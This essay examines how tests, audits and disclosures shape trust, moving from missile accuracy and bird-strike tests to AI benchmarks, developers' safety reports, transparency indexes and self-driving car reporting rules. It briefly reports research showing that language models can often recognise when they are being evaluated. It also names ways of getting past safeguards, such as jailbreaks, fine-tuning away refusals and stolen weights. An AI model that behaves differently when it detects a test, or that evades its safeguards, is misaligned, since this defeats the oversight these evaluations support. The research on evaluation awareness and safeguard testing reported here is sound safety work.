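A service that planned only to threaten cities would have gained almost nothing by reducing its missiles' CEP from 400 metres to 100, so it had little reason to pay for a precise estimate of that figure. The air force cared a great deal about accuracy because it wanted to hit Soviet silos. The navy's early submarine missiles were mainly a threat to cities, and its large effort to measure and improve accuracy came later.

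The air force based its estimates largely on test flights. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test missile launches from Vandenberg* still describes such launches as a way to "verify the accuracy and reliability" of the weapon. The missile in that test flew about 4,200 miles from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. The earth's gravity varies slightly from place to place, and critics argued that small errors in the gravity maps could push every warhead off target in the same direction. Flights over the Pacific would not reveal an error that existed only on the northern route.

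An error like that would matter much more than one would guess from the CEP. In the invented example, a missile with a CEP of 100 metres has a 94% chance of destroying the silo, but only about a 41% chance if its warheads land, on average, 200 metres to one side. Guidance specialists replied that satellites had mapped gravity well enough to keep the error small, but nobody could check this by firing missiles at the Soviet Union. Varying the tests helped only a little. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports one flight of about 5,250 miles, part of a programme that tested the missile's extended range roughly every three years, but engineers could learn more from it about the effect of distance than about the effect of a different route.

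Many of the doubters had their own interests. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), in a discussion of MacKenzie's work, recounts how Barry Goldwater made doubts about missiles part of his 1964 Republican presidential campaign. Goldwater was also a strong supporter of manned bombers, which competed with missiles for money. This helps to explain why he raised the technical objection, though it doesn't make the objection wrong.

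MacKenzie found that the people who produced missile accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them and were fairly cautious. People who used the figures, and who were committed to the missile programme without working on the measurements, were the most confident. Outsiders who opposed the programme or preferred another weapon were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough". *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents it as a schematic pattern that several pieces of research suggest. It isn't a measured curve, and other technologies may not follow it.

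### A chicken in place of a goose

The dispute about missile routes illustrates a problem with every test. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that people can learn about real use from a test only if they judge the two to be similar enough. The two always differ in some way, so a critic who dislikes a result can point to a difference. More testing can show that a particular difference is harmless, but the new test will also differ from real use.

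Bird-strike tests for jet engines are a good example. Before America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new engine, engineers run it at high power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon, as John Downer, another sociologist, describes in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009). The engine has to cope with one four-pound bird, then eight 1.5-pound birds in a volley, and then sixteen three-ounce birds. The rules specify the birds' weight but not their species, so engineers often use chickens, which are cheap but almost never involved in real bird strikes. A duck of the same weight has a different shape and density, which can change the force on the blades.

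Pilots and regulators have argued for years about how fast the birds should travel in the test. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft during takeoff and landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, because aircraft may fly at that speed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade. In an earlier version of the essay, Downer says that both sides ultimately rely on assumptions that nobody has tested or could test.

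The pass mark involves judgement as well. An engine fails the four-pound bird test if it catches fire, breaks apart, throws fragments through its casing or cannot be shut down, but it doesn't have to keep running. Eschenfelder (2000), in *Jet Engine Certification Standards*, warned on behalf of a pilots' association that no jet engine in operation was certified to swallow a single large bird, such as a goose, and continue to operate. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after takeoff, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River. The standard allowed an engine to stop safely after hitting a large bird, which helps much less when both engines stop at once.

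None of this makes the tests useless. Downer notes that aircraft regularly swallow birds with hardly any effect, and that modern aviation has a very good safety record. The evidence for that record comes from millions of flights, and the tests alone could not have supplied it. People also still argue about whether missile tests are realistic. When the head of America's Missile Defense Agency said that an interceptor test had replicated a worrying operational scenario, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) replied that the agency appeared to have simplified the conditions in ways that made success more likely.

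### Checking the checkers

If a test is hard to judge, a regulator may judge the people who run it instead. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) shows that the FAA relies heavily on this approach, appointing engineers who work for the aircraft manufacturers to oversee tests and check designs on its behalf. From 1980 to 1992, the number of these engineers rose by 330%, while the number of FAA certification staff rose by only 31%, leaving about eleven engineers for every staff member. An estimated 75% to 95% of test plans for the Boeing 747-400's advanced computer systems went to these engineers.

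The FAA relies on manufacturers' engineers to assess aircraft partly because manufacturers pay most of the cost. Downer thinks the engineers' knowledge is a more important reason. An engineer who has worked on a system for years notices things that a visiting official would miss, and no rulebook can replace that experience. The FAA therefore assesses whether the engineer is competent and honest, and leaves the engineer to assess the aircraft. But an engineer whose salary comes from the manufacturer may find it hard to report bad news about its product.

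In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors, unable to examine every transaction in a large company, came to examine the company's own systems for catching errors. He argued that the same method spread in Britain to hospitals, universities and environmental management. The organisation writes down its procedures and keeps records to show that staff followed them, and the auditor checks the records. An organisation can pass such a check with good paperwork even if its work is poor. Power also noticed that people seldom doubted auditing itself after a scandal, and usually responded to a failed audit by demanding more or better audits.

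Examining a system can be the best available choice. For example, a hospital inspector learns more from a good record of infections than from watching one operation. Power's argument applies most strongly where nobody compares the paperwork with results. His book describes that situation better than it shows how common it is.

### When schools start working for the score

Audits and tests can also change the people they measure, an effect sociologists call reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it at American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* had begun to rank every year. The magazine combined several measures, including new students' admission test scores, graduates' employment, and each school's reputation among academics and lawyers.

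Schools changed how they spent money and whom they admitted. Some shifted scholarships from students who needed help to students with high test scores. Some placed applicants with lower scores in part-time courses, because the ranking at the time counted only full-time students. Suppose seven full-time students have scores of 154, 156, 158, 160, 162, 164 and 166, so the middle score is 160. Moving the two lowest scorers to the part-time course raises the full-time middle score to 162, although the school is teaching the same people. Schools also sent expensive brochures to academics who would vote on their reputation, and some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

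Espeland and Sauder identify two ways this happens. One is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps accidental difference in rank leads better applicants to choose the higher-ranked school, making the difference real. The other is commensuration, their term for turning unlike qualities into amounts of one thing. A school that is excellent at training lawyers for poor rural areas gets little credit for it if the formula doesn't measure that. Some reactions, such as spending more on careers advice, were probably good for students, so reactivity isn't the same as cheating. But a rising score no longer shows by itself that a school has improved.

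### The case that numbers simply work

Institutions may also adopt measurements because they are useful. Records helped the Babylonians predict eclipses better. The National Research Council criticises the Corps for using cost-benefit analysis as a strict rule, but still considers it important information for comparing projects. If measurements spread because they improve decisions, explanations based on distrust and institutional interests might add little.

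Downer recognises that aviation is a hard case for the sociologists. Regulators expect a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so no test before certification can establish such a rate. In a paper on nuclear energy, Downer argues that these calculations work in practice even though they cannot work in principle. He attributes this to manufacturers' vast experience with earlier aircraft and their caution in changing designs, an explanation he develops in *Rational Accidents*. Industries without that experience can copy the calculations but may not get the same reliability. AI developers release new models every few months, often with abilities that earlier ones lacked, so they can learn less about the next model from past use.

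A number can also be useful without being an accurate prediction. Sociology Lens' *Put to the test* describes a study in which sociologist Nathan Coombs judges bank stress tests by whether they let supervisors take action that would otherwise have been impossible. By that standard, a test could succeed even if the crisis it simulates never happens.

Usefulness explains well why an institution keeps a measurement, but not as well who first pays for it or why an agency that managed for decades without standard methods suddenly needs them. According to Ravetz's summary of Porter's last chapter, high-energy physicists rely heavily on personal knowledge of one another to judge research. It would be odd for leading researchers in a highly quantitative science to depend so much on trust if standard numbers spread only because they were the best way to get reliable knowledge.

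### Predictions for AI safety data

The accounts lead to different expectations about AI. The table gives one for each, along with evidence that would count against it.

| Idea | What to expect with AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust produces numerical rules | Developers and agencies adopt detailed, standard reporting after powerful outsiders challenge their judgement | The most trusted developers adopt strict formats first, with no challenge |
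| Data outlive their first purpose | The longest and most regular series come from records that companies keep for ordinary business, and researchers find safety uses later | The best long series come from projects that set out to study safety |
| Certainty trough | Executives, customers and politicians state test results with fewer doubts than the people who ran the tests | Testers are as confident as the people who quote them |
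| Tests depend on resemblance | People who dislike a result say that the test was unrealistic, whichever way the result points | Both sides agree on what counts as realistic before the test and accept the result |
| Audit moves to paperwork | Regulators check whether a developer has written and followed a procedure more often than they test its models | Regulators regularly test models and act on the results |
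| Reactivity | Developers improve faster on published tests that affect sales or reputation than on similar tests that nobody publishes | Scores rise equally on both |

A case can fit several rows. For example, a law requiring developers to publish their safety procedures might result from distrust and also shift attention to paperwork.

### Benchmarks that change what they measure

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Maria Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about a hundred studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and argued that benchmarks help shape AI development as well as measure it. A laboratory that wants to rank high on a well-known leaderboard will train and choose models with that in mind, much as the law schools chose students.

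*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes a clear example from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had independent random errors of equal size, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. A company could gain from this without training its models for the test.

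How closely tests resemble real use is also a problem for AI outside the laboratory. The sociologist Noortje Marres studied trials of intelligent vehicles on public streets in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. Engineers designed the trials to evaluate vehicles and road users, but she argues that such trials can also test society.

AI models add a difficulty that jet engines don't, because a language model can sometimes recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this using a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. The study measured recognition and did not establish that the models behaved better when they recognised a test. If a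 model does behave differently when it recognises a test, testers have to make the test look real to the model as well as to other engineers.

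## What developers put in their release reports

Most of what the public knows about developers' own safety tests comes from release reports. Until recently no law set the contents of these reports, so they are a fairly good record of what developers choose to disclose. Developers disclose much more about some topics than others. For example, a developer may report in detail on whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but give no figure for the electricity used in training and no information about the people who labelled its data.

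### Seven social impacts, scored from 0 to 3

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a broad count of what release reports leave out. Its researchers collected 186 reports that developers published with new models between 2018 and September 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. They scored each one on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
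- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Tests for help with weapons fell outside the study.

A developer scored 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to interpret it. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The 0.77 may include results that developers published some time after release, because the paper's quarterly scores for release reports alone average about 0.56.

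Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. A release report got a 0 if it omitted electricity, but an academic paper on bias presumably didn't, because they found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject. The 2.64 shows that outsiders who study a subject usually describe their work well. But many models get little outside attention, since evaluators concentrate on popular American and Chinese ones.

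Developers have also been giving less detail. This table combines the paper's quarterly averages for release reports into years.

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The researchers found the same decline within individual companies, so the averages did not fall only because new developers arrived with thin reports. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined in a similar way. The decline in bias reporting may have ended, since the average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only 11 models.

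Environmental impact is the clearest example of something developers knew how to report but stopped reporting. By contrast, hardly any developers have ever reported working conditions. Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%) covered data and moderation labour. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, since only the developer and its contractors know how many people did the work, in which countries and for which tasks.

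### What ten developers gave as reasons

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

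Developers have kept reporting on sensitive content more consistently than on the other subjects. The interviews suggest this is partly because business customers worry about a chatbot producing something offensive, and their risk managers already have a category for that risk. One interviewee thought bias and unequal performance matter less to a company's reputation. Another pointed out that sensitive content is also easier to define and measure.

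Some of the reasons were less self-interested. Interviewees complained that most of the seven subjects have no good tests, that designing new ones takes a lot of time, and that non-profit developers lack the staff to do it. Even a willing developer may struggle to work out its environmental impact, because that depends partly on where the data centre is. One interviewee said some providers won't reveal even the zip code.

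An employee who admits that their company downplays bias is probably telling the truth, since the admission makes the company look bad. But ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, and the sample included few people from small organisations or from outside Europe and North America. The scores measure only how fully a developer described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a clear account of a badly designed test could earn a 3.

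### How much did transparency fall in 2025?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer companies but many more topics, from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The Index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney both scored 14.

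The two averages cover different companies, so the 17-point fall does not necessarily mean that scores collapsed. The scores for the nine companies that appear in both years are below. AI21 Labs' 2024 figure comes from The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency*.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
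| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

These companies lost about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall come from the change in membership. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the Index in 2025 with an average of 21.5, and the five companies that left it had averaged a little over 60.

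Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues left only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They altered 36 and added 55 new ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for in the later stages of development.

All nine companies wrote their own submissions in 2024, but in 2025 the Index team prepared Anthropic's and Mistral's from public information. The team's submissions scored about half as high as the ones that companies wrote themselves, partly because a company can use its own submission to disclose new information. Mistral's flagship model had also changed from one that anyone could download to one that customers could use only through an online service.

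The 2024 average may have been unusually high because companies submitted their own reports for the first time that year. Stanford CRFM (2024), the research centre behind the Index, found that companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. Much of the rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 therefore came from asking companies directly.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from a few cases where the same company disclosed something one year and left it out the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in 2024 but gave no size in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency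 Index* (2025).

The December 2025 edition still seems to be the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), a study of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, took its 24 indicators from that edition.

IBM scored 95 in a year when most companies disclosed less. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions and to distrust a seller who won't answer them. IBM advertises its Granite models on trust and governance. These high scores are roughly what the theory of unraveling predicts when buyers are sceptical, though Amazon, which the Index also classes as business-focused, scored only 39.

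IBM may also have had less to protect. It put the total cost of the small Granite model in the Index at about $10 million, and Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. Nearly all of IBM's answers also copied the format of the Index team's examples, so part of its score of 95 reflects how carefully it filled in the form.

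### From model cards to weapons tests

Safety results make up only a small part of the Index. The figures below show how many of the 13 companies published each of three kinds of results, and how many also released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

| Kind of result | Companies that published it | Companies that made it repeatable |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 | 2 |
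| What risks it poses | 4 | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies that tested a model for risks before releasing it and published the results with it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

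Release reports began as model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, partly to show whether a model worked better for some groups of people than for others. These short documents would also give the model's intended uses. In 2022, researchers at Meta proposed system cards to explain how a whole AI system fits together. OpenAI used the same name in 2023 for its document on GPT-4's risks and safeguards. That document also described how reviewers and automated classifiers caught people who misused OpenAI's models.

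By 2024 several developers were reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with severe harm such as making weapons or attacking computer networks. The amount of detail varied widely. In its system card for o1, OpenAI gave scores and described its methods for tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in only one sentence, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. DeepSeek gave no safety results for its V3 model. Alibaba briefly reported how often Qwen-2 complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and privacy.

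Wan and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies began saying they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to a level acceptable for release. A developer that says this can no longer argue that its model is too weak to pose a serious risk, so it has to show that the safeguards work, which requires another set of tests.

Reporting on other harms didn't grow in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness or privacy.

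This imbalance seems to reflect companies' choices about which harms to document, not only how careful they are. Anthropic and Google both have plenty of skilled staff, but they emphasised different harms. Anthropic met 60% of the Index's indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards, but its release reports averaged only 0.51 out of 3 on the seven social impacts, with 0 for both environmental costs and labour. Google met only 20% of the risk indicators but had the highest social-impact average of the 16 developers in the ICML paper's main table, at 1.30.

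### Why would a company publish weapons results?

Internal release rules probably do the most to explain what developers report. If a company has promised to hold back or restrict any model above a certain level of danger, it has to measure the danger before each release. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 seem to result from such a rule. They recorded whether the model had crossed set thresholds, which is what someone deciding on a release needs to know. No comparable rule requires developers to measure a model's carbon emissions before releasing it.

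But a rule like this only obliges a company to run the test. The company can use the result to make its decision without publishing it. In the 2025 Index, seven companies disclosed their risk thresholds and four published risk results at release, so at least three of those that disclosed thresholds didn't publish results at release. Companies also write these rules themselves, so the rules can't fully explain why some companies chose to be bound by them and others didn't.

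The main laws came too late to have started the practice. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing results of weapons-related evaluations in 2024, while the European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Companies may still have published early to influence or prevent the rules. The EU's law still requires little publication about safety tests. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, encourages them to consider making their documents public. California has since created a duty to publish.

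Law seems to affect which risks companies write about, because a company that leaves out a risk named in law would have to justify the omission. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a serious risk, and Wan and colleagues point out that Google's latest safety framework covers it too.

Companies' disclosures are also influenced somewhat by a wish to look good to researchers. When the Index team sent companies their draft scores in 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. Their scores rose by nearly 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. At least some of the points came from new information, so this reactivity was fairly useful. The effect has limits, though. The five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that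 large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Reputation doesn't easily explain why developers favor weapons tests over bias tests in their release reports. Many academics study bias, so a developer that cared equally about everyone's good opinion would report both. For reputation to explain the choice, developers would have to care more about the opinion of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks, perhaps because they hire them. The interviews don't settle whether reputation is the reason.

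Most of the conclusions companies publish about their models' risks are reassuring. Meta, for example, said that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. This suggests that advertising is not the main motive, because companies would then compete to publish alarming results. A model capable enough in chemistry to worry a weapons expert could probably also help a drug company. Nine of the 13 companies published no risk results at release, although nearly all published results on their models' abilities. Wan and colleagues think the fear of lawsuits may be one reason.

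Advertising may matter more for tests of hacking than for tests of weapons knowledge, because security firms will pay for hacking ability, while no legitimate customer wants help with nerve gas. It may also influence how prominently a company presents the results it publishes. But it seems a weaker reason to run expensive tests than a rule that blocks the release until they are done.

### Testing before and after safeguards

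A release report can include many results and still leave out half of what a reader needs. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should test a model twice. The first test, on a version that refuses nothing, shows what the model can do. The second, on the version customers get, shows whether the safeguards stop people from using those abilities.

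An attacker can get past safeguards in several ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, can remove its tendency to refuse. An attacker could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it without the company's filters. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can do this without stealing them. Together, the two tests give four possible situations, each requiring a different decision.

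| | The released version refuses dangerous requests | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Possibly safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Possibly safe as an online service, if the company protects the weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

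Readers need the first test's results to choose between the rows and the second's to choose between the columns. The paper's March 2025 review found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI did for o1, which the paper praises as a precedent. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often they still refused, and gave no results for the versions it released. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. At the time, Google let customers fine-tune that model on any data, so customers could easily have trained the safeguards away.

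The same team, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, tried the idea on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

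| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on chemistry knowledge, so a knowledge test alone would have made them look equally risky. A refusal test alone would not have distinguished o1 from the two models with lower knowledge scores. Bowen and colleagues set their limits at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and they say that both numbers are arbitrary. The experiment shows why a reader needs both results, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o was dangerous, partly because answering exam questions falls far short of making a weapon.

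### When the result doesn't support the conclusion

Some developers draw conclusions in their reports that their evidence doesn't support. Meta, for instance, reported tests of its models' hacking skills "without guardrails", but the models in those tests kept refusing requests. If a model can complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random, it will score about 40. A reader who believes that the safeguards were off will conclude that the model can complete only about 40 tasks, though it could complete 80 for someone who removed them.

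Meta's sentence on Llama 3.1 leaves out whether the company tested the model with or without safeguards, and how large an improvement in a user's abilities it would have counted as meaningful. Readers need both details to judge how informative a failure to detect an improvement is. Even a careful test without safeguards gives only a minimum for what a model can do, because an attacker may find better prompts or tools than the testers did.

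Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused requests more often than earlier models, but didn't give the rates. The refusal rate could have risen from 40% to 80%, or only from 2% to 4%, in which case the model would still comply with nearly every dangerous request.

Publishing a full set of questions and answers on biological weapons could help someone build one. The March 2025 paper therefore accepts Anthropic's approach as a minimum. Under this approach, a developer can state whether its model crossed a defined threshold without publishing the questions, and give the details privately to a government institute. A draft of the EU's code of practice partly matched the paper's main proposal by asking developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. But that comparison would go into a document for the regulator, which the public might never see.

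### Late and missing reports

A report published after the model's release is less useful because customers have already decided whether to adopt the model, and outside researchers have lost the chance to raise objections before people depend on it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing these documents.

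OpenAI also released a product before its safety report. According to Bowen and colleagues, the company described o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool, as "medium" risk and promised a system card for later, so for a while readers had OpenAI's conclusion without the results behind it. Bowen and colleagues' article, dated July 2025, still treats the card as missing, but Wan and colleagues quote from an o3 system card, so that part must have been out of date or soon became so.

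Stanford HAI notes that Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish a model card, which made it the only large American technology company in the Index besides IBM to disclose anything about the environmental impact of building its model. The card reported training emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent based on where Meta used the electricity, and a second figure of 0 because Meta matches its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. The Index gave Meta no points on safeguards built into the model.

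The missing information matters more for Llama 4 than it would for an online service because Meta can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can partly fill the gap by running their own tests, but those won't show what Meta found before release and decided to accept.

### Why results stay unpublished

The usual explanations for unpublished safety work are the time it takes to write up, the risk of helping criminals, the risk of helping competitors, and the fear of bad publicity. Each accounts for some gaps in release reports much better than others.

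Time limits what developers can report. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Index because its team was too busy, and those that did take part had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request. A team preparing a release may also need time to explain test results that only its own engineers can follow. But lack of time doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which takes seconds. It also doesn't justify leaving out carbon emissions if a company has already calculated them for an earlier model and could use the same method again.

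The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the details of a weapons test, and Google applies similar reasoning more widely. It told the Index team that information about training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful examples for the model to learn from. It also argued that figures on computing could help "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. Neither argument applies much to information about how a company treats its data labellers. The security argument can also be overstated. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think they could do so with little or no loss of security.

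Competition is the reason companies give most readily for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. This reason is plausible for training data and computing, where a rival could copy a good decision. It would also explain why the companies with the largest models tend to disclose the least about how they built them. For training data, competition is hard to separate from legal risk, because several developers face copyright lawsuits and a list of sources would help the plaintiffs.

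Fear of bad publicity seems the best explanation for withholding bias scores, since a rival would learn very little from them. This fear accounts for the subjects on which reports have grown thinner, and it is the only motive that developers' staff volunteered anonymously. Wan and colleagues describe official explanations that companies gave the Index team, and none of them mentions it. A company can hardly write on a public form that it is withholding a result because the result looks bad, so official reasons will tend to overstate the importance of secrecy and security.

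These motives also affect whether companies run evaluations at all. One interviewee said that companies run them to comply with regulations and to understand their own risks, and a company can do both without publishing anything. But if no release rule or customer requires a test, and a bad result would only embarrass the company, the easiest choice is not to run it.

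## Crash and disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Companies that put self-driving cars on American roads have less choice about what they report than developers of language models, who mostly decide for themselves what goes into a release report. California made these companies report every year how often people or software switched off automated driving, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has made them report crashes. Both regulators rewrote their rules in 2025 and 2026.

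The rules depend on how much of the driving a system does. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver constantly watches the road. Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" are Level 2 in privately owned cars. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving in at least some conditions, and NHTSA calls it an automated driving system. This group includes the robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

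### California's disengagement counts

A disengagement happens when automated driving stops because the technology has failed or because safety requires a person to take control immediately. A company testing cars in California had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of its automated miles, its disengagements and the reasons for them. Each report covered the twelve months to the end of November and was due on 1 January.

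Miles per disengagement is an unreliable measure of safety because companies had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count. When a test driver takes over near a reversing lorry, for example, someone at the company has to judge whether the car would have hit it. Apple's report for the year to November 2018 listed 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, or about one every 1.1 miles. In July of that year, Apple had begun counting only "important" disengagements, roughly those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. From then on it reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved that summer, but the new way of counting surely explains most of the more than thousandfold difference.

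The count also depended on where a company tested, since drivers have fewer reasons to intervene in a quiet suburb than in central San Francisco. It covered only cars under a testing permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The disengagement rule probably didn't cover most of those passenger miles, so the public got the least information about the cars in heaviest use.

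In April 2026 the DMV abolished disengagement reports. Companies now report these things instead:

- **Immobilisations**, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, on site or remotely. The company states how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
- **Hard braking** on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, if the car slows at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). This applies only to cars under a testing permit.
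- **System failures** that made a test driver take over.
- **Total miles driven**.

The failure reports still cover broken technology, as the old definition did, but no longer require a guess about what the car would have done. Companies will find it harder to dispute a braking threshold in metres per second. Immobilisation counts will still need some interpretation, because people can stop the cars on purpose, as activists did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

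The DMV had previously learned of immobilisations only from social media and the news. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it has not crashed, so companies would not have to report it under the federal crash rules either. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

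### Which crashes NHTSA hears about

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, requires the companies it lists (currently 106 makers and operators of automated vehicles and equipment) to report certain crashes. Private owners do not have to report. A crash may be reportable if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The table shows how soon a report is due after the company learns of the crash.

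| Result of the crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
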